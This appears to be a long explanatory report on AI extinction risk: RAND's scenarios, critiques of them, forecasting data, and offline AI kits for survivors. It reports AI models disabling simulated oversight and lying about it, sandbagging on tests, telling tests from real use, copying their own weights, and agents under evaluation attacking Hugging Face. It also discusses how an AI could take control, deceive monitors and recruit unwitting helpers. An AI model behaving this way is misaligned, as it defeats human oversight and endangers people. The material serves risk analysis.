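In RAND's analysis, isolated communities are the main obstacle to killing everyone. The team thought that engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But communities would cut themselves off when they heard about the disease, and making it deadlier wouldn't help it reach them. An AI would have to find these groups afterwards and infect them or kill them in some other way, using machines or human helpers that were still working after most of humanity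 had died.

Isolation protects a community only if it learns of the danger before the infection arrives and can feed itself until the danger has passed. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone, if the survivors could not sustain themselves or reproduce. RAND could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

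RAND has since looked at how to prevent such attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report that calls AI-enabled biological weapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and sets out nine strategies against the various people who might make them. "Manageable" here refers to preventing a catastrophe, not to how many people would survive if prevention failed.

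### Deliberate warming

Vermeer does not expect ordinary climate change to kill everyone, even if an AI made it worse, because people could move to cooler places and eventually to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

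The authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They did not describe nuclear war or disease this way. Distance protects some people from both, but it would protect nobody if the planet were too hot everywhere.

The authors admit that an AI's contribution is much less clear. A government with a large chemical industry could in principle do the same, although its own people would die too. An AI would have to organise the manufacturing while hiding its purpose and effects from international monitors. The scenario is therefore good evidence that a deliberate act could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that AI makes such an act more likely.

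An attacker might also combine methods. The RAND authors suggest that a disease might not have to kill nearly everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived. They also think a collapse could leave even a viable population at high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Rodriguez is less worried about this because she expects a fairly quick recovery. RAND's point about combinations is harder to answer, because a combination of methods might kill everyone even if each method would fail by itself.

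### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to kill everyone:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to deceive those who might stop it;
- the ability to keep operating without human support.

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

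These four capabilities would probably not appear independently, since an AI that could run a chemical plant without people would probably also be good at breaking into computers and persuading people. If each had an independent 50% chance of appearing, all four would appear together about 6% of the time. If one advance supplied them all at once, the chance would be close to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of requirements is not always reassuring.

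Official assessments have mostly examined whether AI could escape human control in a way that people could not easily reverse, which is a lower bar than extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at the necessary level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reached the same conclusion in August, as did Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) in September. Both relied on the February report, so neither is independent confirmation. The February report also predates the serious incidents of the summer.

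### An objective of extinction

RAND researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could kill everyone by accident. Their study leaves out the possibility that an AI would overheat the planet as a side effect of its industry, without wishing to harm anyone.

Training can give an AI goals that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. In a far more serious case in 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises an assessment of the attack by an independent panel of 40 experts. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and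 an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

METR, which investigated the incident, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. An AI that will break into another company's computers for the sake of a test is alarming, but no incident so far is evidence of an AI that aims to kill everyone.

The panel's default explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It worries more that companies' current training methods may give agents goals nobody chose, and that agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

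A person could also give an AI the objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they think humans should have less control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people could deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Few people would want everyone dead, but if a powerful enough AI were freely available, one such person might be enough. RAND's first requirement is therefore easier to meet than it seems.

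### Control of physical systems

Agents have got into computers they had no permission to use, but breaking into a company's servers does not show that they could take control of a missile launcher or a chemical plant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the damage an AI could do depends on how important the systems around it are, what it can reach from them and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself, while a customer-service chatbot could not.

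An AI would also have to keep a plan going for a long time. The February report found that agents still failed reliably on longer tasks, although the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Those findings are already out of date. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and by May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours of skilled work. Building a secret chemical industry, however, would probably take years and would depend on many things that software tests do not cover.

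People might be slow to respond if an AI did get that far. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different, and sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so widely.

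The organisers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence about how prepared governments are, not about how likely such an attack is. It also concerned a cyberattack that the participants survived. Still, an attacker gains time if its opponents spend the first days arguing about who attacked them.

### Persuasion and deception

The experimental evidence is strongest here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight systems and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In a third experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly.

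The same report notes that in most cases these attempts failed in basic ways or researchers detected them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record can include only the deceptions that somebody noticed. Leading models can now often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The deception in RAND's scenarios would also have to last much longer. Lying to one evaluator is easier than misleading plant managers, suppliers and inspectors for years while a dangerous stockpile grows. An AI might avoid this problem by splitting the work so that nobody saw the whole project. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. These workers would then only have to believe they were doing an ordinary job.

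### Operating without human support

The clearest reason to think that today's AI systems could not kill everyone is that AI depends heavily on human industry. RAND wrote that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". In the disease scenario, the shutdown would come just when the AI needed to search for isolated communities.

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs the support of tens of millions of people. If the number is between 8 million and 80 million, that is 0.1% to 1% of humanity. AI would then lose that support by the time 99% to 99.9% of people had died, with at least 8 million still alive. It would probably fail much sooner, because the dead would include most of the people who run power stations and repair networks.

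*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's general argument that humanity would survive because superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself without people. But a superintelligence would presumably know that it depended on people, and could wait until robots can do the necessary jobs.

An AI that copied itself to another server would still need people to keep that server running. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) to new servers, but early in 2026 models still could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers. The physical obstacles to running without people are harder to overcome, because robots remain clumsy and chips come from thousands of specialised suppliers.

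An AI would not need all of that industry for a short campaign, however. Processors last for years, so it could search for survivors without new chips, provided that it had electricity, communications and enough working machines. RAND assumed that robots would need much more development before they could spread disease, but one reader of the Observatory's reply thought that drones were probably already good enough. To kill everyone, the AI would have to find every group of survivors before its power supplies and machines broke down. Today's AI would almost certainly fail to do so, because there are so many islands, mountain valleys and polar settlements to search.

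Deliberate warming is an exception. The AI would need human industry to make the gases, but they would go on heating the planet for centuries whether or not it was still running. The Sociable lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and an objective of extinction as requirements for this scenario, but not survival without people. Vermeer's claim that every AI would need all four capabilities therefore seems too strong, as an AI that did not aim to survive might manage with the other three.

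### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction risks, thinks that RAND should have studied how an AI could take control rather than how it could kill everyone. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. In the Observatory's view, an AI could gain control in a similar way, perhaps helped by propaganda that leaves people unwilling to resist, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

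The Rotterdam example shows that taking over a country can require far fewer deaths than RAND's scenarios involve, but not that killing everyone afterwards would be easy. The German occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews over several years and with the cooperation of Dutch officials, while thousands of others survived in hiding. This history is a reason to doubt the claim, made in the discussion of the reply, that killing a population becomes trivial once it has lost control to advanced technology, although an AI might search more thoroughly than the occupiers did.

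The stronger part of the Observatory's argument is about time. RAND's isolated communities are safe largely because the AI in the scenarios is in a hurry. An AI that already governed the world could keep people working in its power stations until robots could replace them. It could order factories to make whatever it needed without hiding why, and search one island after another for decades. Governing the world would give the AI some of RAND's four capabilities and time to acquire the others. It would still need a reason to kill everyone. The Observatory's reply does not try to establish one, and it praises RAND for concentrating on what AI could do instead of what it would want.

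The Observatory also objects that three scenarios cannot set a limit on what a superintelligence might do. RAND gave no reason why an AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and nobody can reliably predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. This objection is correct and rules out any claim that AI could not cause extinction, but Vermeer does not make that claim. The Observatory also says RAND found all three routes highly unlikely. That is not quite accurate, because the team judged disease a plausible threat and deliberate warming a true one. The title and summary of Vermeer's article stress how hard extinction would be, which probably encouraged that reading.

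### The case for a narrow study

One reader defended RAND by pointing out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. Anyone who thinks RAND missed an important method could describe it, and the reader complained that the Observatory had not. Critics have good reasons not to publish a detailed plan for killing everyone, but unless they name a method at least in general terms, nobody can check whether it would reach the last survivors.

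Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more broadly that critics who say the company's work will destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer. RAND's scenarios are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. A physicist could dispute the amount of smoke, and an epidemiologist the number of communities that would escape infection. The Observatory concedes that calculations can do little to prove or disprove its own account of a takeover, and calls this a frustrating feature of the subject.

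RAND has also studied loss of control. Vermeer co-wrote the report on the cyberattack exercise, which began with rogue agents already spread around the world, the point at which the Observatory thinks an extinction analysis should begin. But the exercise ended with advice to the American president and did not continue the scenario to see who survived. The two studies therefore leave a gap between an AI gaining control and the last person dying. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an AI failure to extinction needs its own evidence, and that researchers can learn little about overall risk from blocking one route until they have examined the alternatives.

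A study like RAND's can provide much stronger evidence that one method of extinction would work than that no method would. One sound example is enough to show that extinction is physically possible, and the warming scenario may be that example. The failure of three methods would be little evidence that a fourth would fail. The negative results still have some value because a few of the limits don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Today's 12,000 warheads are too few to hit every village, however intelligent the attacker, although an AI with its own factories could build more.

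This also affects what advice the study can support. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value the benefits it is likely to bring, and the Observatory criticises him for discouraging a pause. RAND's scenarios don't settle that dispute, since the team measured neither the benefits of AI nor the probability of extinction. The scenarios more directly support his recommendations to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases and watch more closely for pandemics. All three would also help against human attackers. Restricting the gases may matter most for survival, because deliberate warming is the only method in the study that would leave no refuge on Earth.

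## Forecasts of how many people would survive catastrophes of different kinds

Vermeer's team at RAND declined to estimate the probability of extinction, but thousands of other people have, in tournaments, in surveys and on forecasting sites. Their answers show how they weigh the arguments, not whether a particular method would kill everyone. Forecasters who have compared causes think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear war or a pandemic to leave no survivors.

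### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Over four stages they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They were scored on how close those predictions about the others came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that participants could also win prizes for well-argued explanations. These rewards encourage people to think carefully, but not necessarily to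 be right. Someone who put extinction risk at 20% would score the same as someone who put it at 0.01% if they made the same predictions about everyone else.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100 and, in the last column, a rough value for *x*, the conditional extinction risk.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
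|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Non-human causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

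The AI figures come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, but only 13 nuclear experts answered. The organisers left the pathogen questions out of the tournament because their funders feared the discussion might spread dangerous information. They asked those questions once, in a later survey, so the answers did not go through the tournament's four stages.

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Even so, their figures imply an 82% chance that at least 5,000 people would survive an AI catastrophe. The AI experts' figures imply a 75% chance. Many participants doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places. The experts' implied 25% chance of extinction matches Greenblatt's estimate, but his is the chance of extinction after an AI takeover,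 which might kill far fewer than 10% of people.

The 1% for engineered pathogens is higher than the 0.2% that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* derived from the same tournament. The two sets of extinction figures agree, but that paper's yearly pandemic risk of 0.08% adds up to about 6% by 2100, not 0.8%, so that figure probably includes pandemics that would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

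Each of these ratios is one median divided by another, which isn't the same as the median of the participants' own ratios. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1%. Their own values of *x* are 50%, 1% and 1%, so the median is 1%. But dividing the median extinction forecast (0.1%) by the median catastrophe forecast (2%) gives 5%. The ratios in the table could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction.

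The ratio for AI also depends heavily on the date. The superforecasters' medians imply that 1% of AI catastrophes by 2030 would end in extinction, rising to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They may have expected later AI systems to be much better at reaching every survivor. But their ratio for nuclear war also rose about ninefold, from 0.2% to 2%, and it is hard to see why nuclear wars would become so much more likely to kill everyone. Some of the rise may just reflect the difficulty of telling a 0.001% chance from a 0.0001% one.

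Participants who were good at predicting the others' answers tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, 16 people, gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.088% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of about 5%. For the top fifth of AI experts the ratio was 8%, but that group had only five people. If people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting the distant future, the full groups' ratios of 18% and 25% are much too high. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters may instead have scored well because they are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with each other. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

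### If general AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that general AI had arrived by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would. Under this assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts, of whom just over 20 answered, raised theirs from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 7%, so the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come after 2100, while the experts expected nearly all of it before then.

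The wording of the questions weakens this evidence that forecasters consider general AI much more dangerous than AI overall. In the tournament, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but in the follow-up they asked how likely extinction was without naming a cause. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 from any cause was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in all fields, the same figures as in the follow-up. Some or even all of the rise could therefore come from participants counting nuclear war and other dangers. But participants had just spent months discussing AI risk and may have taken the question to be about AI, which is how Hadshar reads their answers.

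The organisers did not ask about a catastrophe under the same assumption, so *x* for general AI cannot be calculated from the tournament.

### Anchoring, selection and accuracy

People find it hard to put numbers on very unlikely events, and the form of the question can change their answers enormously. When the institute also surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if it asked for percentages, but about one in 15 million if it asked for odds and gave different examples of rare events. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but thought superforecasters and experts would be less prone to it. One critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change an expert's estimate a thousandfold.

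An error of this kind would probably make *x* too high. Someone who thinks extinction is a one-in-a-million event might write 0.1% because it looks very small, yet the same person could write 5% for a catastrophe and mean it accurately. The answers on nuclear war may show this error. The superforecasters' ratio is nearly 200 times Luke Oman's upper guess of 0.01% for the largest modelled war, and the nuclear experts' is almost 700 times that guess. Both groups may have imagined wars with far larger arsenals, but it seems at least as likely that their ratios are higher because people rarely write numbers as small as Oman's.

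Earlier estimates could have influenced the AI forecasts too, raising some and lowering others. The organisers gave participants a list of seven, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others avoided going above the 10% on the list because they did not want to look extreme.

The choice of experts also matters. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world. There are also complaints about the superforecasters. One person with no forecasting record believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, and others remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening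 by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote that many of his colleagues dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. *Is it so much to ask* takes his account as support for the view that people who give very low estimates don't understand the problem of aligning AI, though the writer admits to being biased. Later events partly support McCluskey's account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers checked the first 38 questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on four tests, and experts 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

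Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Participants who misjudged how fast AI would improve also have more reason to revise *p*, the chance of an AI catastrophe, than *x*, because faster progress, such as an AI winning a mathematics medal sooner than expected, does not make people in New Zealand easier to kill.

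Months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern is a reason for caution about the higher estimates, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a danger that depends on very advanced AI would be small in the short run and could be large later.

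### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagreed

In the institute's 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out whether more time and better discussion would help. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried expert spent 31.

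By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their median estimates of existential risk from AI had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the others. The two sides then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

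They mostly agreed on how likely powerful AI was to arrive. The sceptics gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%. One of their main disagreements was directly about *x*, because it concerned whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

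The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The others pointed out that the arrival of humans on most continents had often led to the extinction of large mammals. That comparison supports both sides, since people helped to wipe out many large animals but have never got rid of rats. Whether humans would fare like the large animals or like the rats depends on whether an AI could find small, scattered groups, so using the comparison to predict human survival means assuming the answer.

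The study can't provide a value for *x*, because it also counted collapses with survivors as existential catastrophes. But it suggests that further debate won't settle the matter. The sceptics said they would give more weight to demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to long chains of argument. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though it didn't show an ability to hunt down survivors.

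### The Ragnarök questions

Anyone can post predictions on Metaculus. In 2018 a user called Tamay began its Ragnarök series of questions about global catastrophes. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Other questions ask whether AI, nuclear war or something else would be responsible and, if a catastrophe of each kind happened, whether it would reduce the population by at least 95%. Forecasters therefore estimate the conditional risk directly, and researchers don't have to divide one forecast by another. However, these are forecasts of near-extinction rather than extinction.

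In September 2023, forecasts from the series, with more weight on people who had been accurate before, gave these figures for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Near-extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Biotechnology, including engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |

Both AI figures had roughly doubled since June 2022, so the ratio had hardly changed. Forecasters had come to think an AI catastrophe was more likely, but not that it would be deadlier. The ratio for nuclear war is about the same as in the tournament, even though near-extinction is a much lower threshold than extinction.

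Answers to the direct question about AI have been far less stable. In about October 2024, the median answer from 226 forecasters in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* was 68%. On Metaculus, the answer had fallen to 57% by late December, with only four more forecasters, and to 22% by August 2025. By June 2026 it had risen back to 30%, with 329 forecasters. These figures include all users' forecasts without extra weight for past accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 2023 table.

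Multiplying the answers together shows how much this matters:

| | October 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 30% | 35% |
| AI responsible, if there is a catastrophe | 37% | 28% |
| At least 95% fall in population, if AI is responsible | 68% | 22% |
| Implied chance of near-extinction from AI | 7.5% | 2.2% |

The implied chance of an AI catastrophe was about 11% at the first date and 10% at the second, so nearly all of the fall in the bottom row came from a change in how deadly people thought the catastrophe would be. No discovery in those ten months seems to justify such a large change. It more probably happened because new users joined and others changed their minds about a question on which there is very little evidence. The equivalent Metaculus forecast for nuclear war was 5% in both December 2024 and October 2025, perhaps because people can check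 their intuitions against climate and famine models.

A median also hides wide disagreement. For a catastrophe from any cause, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a median of 33%, but a quarter of forecasters gave answers below 14% and another quarter gave answers above 52%. The December 2024 median for nuclear near-extinction was 5%, but the mean was 11.2%, because some people gave much higher answers. Someone planning for the worst might reasonably consider those higher answers as well as the median.

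The forecasts also sometimes conflict with each other. In October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) put extinction from any cause at 1%. On another question, 76 people gave a 2% chance that AI alone would reduce the population below 5,000 by then. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the difference between extinction and 5,000 survivors. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also had a forecast of 2%, from 142 people.

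One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy was to predict the lowest possible chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to deduct points if the prediction was wrong. Another replied that anyone answering today would almost certainly be dead by 2100 or no longer care about the points, so even a slight wish to be accurate should matter more than the score. That is a convincing answer to the worry about cheating. A bigger problem is that people forecasting extinction never get the repeated corrections that make people good at predicting elections.

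### Forecasts of recovery

A few Metaculus questions are about what would happen after a very large fall in population. In Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), 56 people gave a median forecast of 1,300 years for the population to return to a billion. A population of 100 million would reach a billion in that time if it grew by less than 0.2% a year. Rodriguez thought a farming society could grow tenfold in about 240 years. The forecasters may have expected long periods without growth, or a population that started well below 100 million.

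Forecasters were more hopeful about somewhat larger groups of survivors. As of October 2025, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million this century. 28 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the population would reach 5 billion by the year 3000 if people survived those 20 years. In December 2024, 25 people had put that chance at 66% on Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*.

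Five billion people probably could not feed themselves without modern fertiliser and transport, so this question is a reasonable test of whether industry would recover along with the population. Together, the two later figures imply a 58% chance of avoiding extinction and then recovering to that level. But they cover every kind of catastrophe, and the prospects could be much worse after an AI takeover, because the AI might stop people from rebuilding. Since Metaculus users consider AI the most likely cause of such a large fall in population, some of them may already have allowed for this.

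### Newer surveys

The largest recent survey is by AI Impacts, which has run it since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or higher.

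These figures seem far higher than the tournament's, but the question covers loss of power as well as extinction and, in its general form, has no 2100 deadline. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the most worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound its methods are. Even if the methods are sound, the answers don't give a separate estimate for extinction.

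The researchers' answers about timing are a reason to prefer the higher tournament forecasts, which assumed general AI. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they did not give the automation of every occupation a 50% chance until 2098. If the tournament's follow-up question was about AI, its figures imply that the superforecasters saw at most a 23% chance that general AI would arrive by 2070. That looks low now, and anyone who raised it would also have to raise the chance of extinction.

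Some people who work on AI have given much higher estimates. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade above 10%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. He gave that estimate in a series of interviews whose organisers admit that they mostly reached people with something to say. These estimates don't show how common such views are among well-informed people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced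 AI, but someone might favour that without expecting extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's results from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI improves slowly, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some panel members thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before any single event killed a tenth of humanity. The published results do not include a forecast of extinction, so they update *p* but not *x*.

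These forecasts show how AI could change the odds of surviving a catastrophe. Experts attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. If 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of all others left no survivors, as the superforecasters' 2022 medians suggest for AI and nuclear war, the average chance that a catastrophe would leave no survivors would be about 7% with slow progress and 13% with rapid progress. That chance would almost double even if no kind of catastrophe became deadlier, because AI catastrophes, which people are least likely to survive, would make up a larger share of the total.

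## Tests of AI as a guide for survivors, and the cost of depending on it

These forecasts cover only the dangers of AI. Researchers have also tested AI on small parts of the work of helping survivors of a war or pandemic, and have begun to measure whether people lose skills when they rely on it.

### Running a model without the internet

To run a language model, a program loads the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, into a computer's memory. The program splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then uses the weights to calculate a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. None of this needs the internet if the program and the weights are already on the computer.

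Memory is usually the main limit, because the whole file has to fit in it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 GB, more memory than most laptops have. Engineers therefore round the weights until each takes about half a byte, which usually makes the answers slightly worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried a rounded version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. Rounding had shrunk the file from 55.6 GB to 16.8 GB, and the model wrote about 26 tokens a second, faster than most people read. He also found a much smaller Google model "genuinely useful" on an iPhone.

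Willison keeps a few open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (Willison, 2025), he repeats what he told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review, that the stick is like "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" and could help him reboot society. He calls this his dystopian backup plan and doesn't seem entirely serious. But "faulty" is fair, because when Huckins ran a model with about a billion weights on an old iPhone, it constantly made things up.

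Anyone with room for the faulty Wikipedia usually has room for the real one too:

| File | Size |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, Google's model for phones | 2.54 GB |
| English Wikipedia, text only | 13.82 GB |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, rounded | 16.8 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 55.6 GB |
| English Wikipedia with images | about 125 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original | 807 GB |

An old laptop can display Wikipedia using very little power, and Wikipedia's articles contain far fewer made-up claims than a small model's answers. But readers have to know what to look up. Someone who has never heard of sepsis could still tell a model that they were shivering and that a cut on their arm had become hot and swollen.

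### Linking a model to a library

Survivors could combine a model with a library through a method called retrieval. When someone asks a question, a program searches the stored documents, adds the most relevant passages to the question, and has the model answer from them. The model then has to guess less, and the user can check its answer against the passages.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket RAG*, built a system like this for Android phones, using no more than 2 GB of memory. They cut emergency-care manuals from the World Health Organization into short passages. A keyword search narrows thousands of passages to fewer than 50, and the program then ranks those by

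score = 0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.4 × share of the question's medical keywords found in the passage.

They tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical first aid, drawn from one of the organisation's manuals. A model with 0.6 billion weights got 80.5% right from memory and 94.5% with their best search method, cutting its mistakes from 39 to 11. Another small model scored 31% from memory, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Search raised its score to only 64%, so good reference material did not fully make up for the model's weakness. The test was also quite easy, because the models only had to recognise the right option and could search material that covered the questions.

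Several kits combine an AI model with a library. The best known may be Project NOMAD, free software that Chris Sherwood of Crosstalk Solutions started in 2025. Starry Hope, a website that covers small computers, reported that more than 43,000 people had bookmarked it on the software site GitHub by mid-November 2026, though that doesn't show how many have installed it. NOMAD offers Wikipedia, school courses, street maps and medical and survival references, which any phone or laptop in the house can open over Wi-Fi. Project NOMAD's *Questions & Answers* describes the AI as optional and "a tool, not an oracle", and advises users to trust the stored references over its answers. Similar devices sold ready-made cost $200 to $700.

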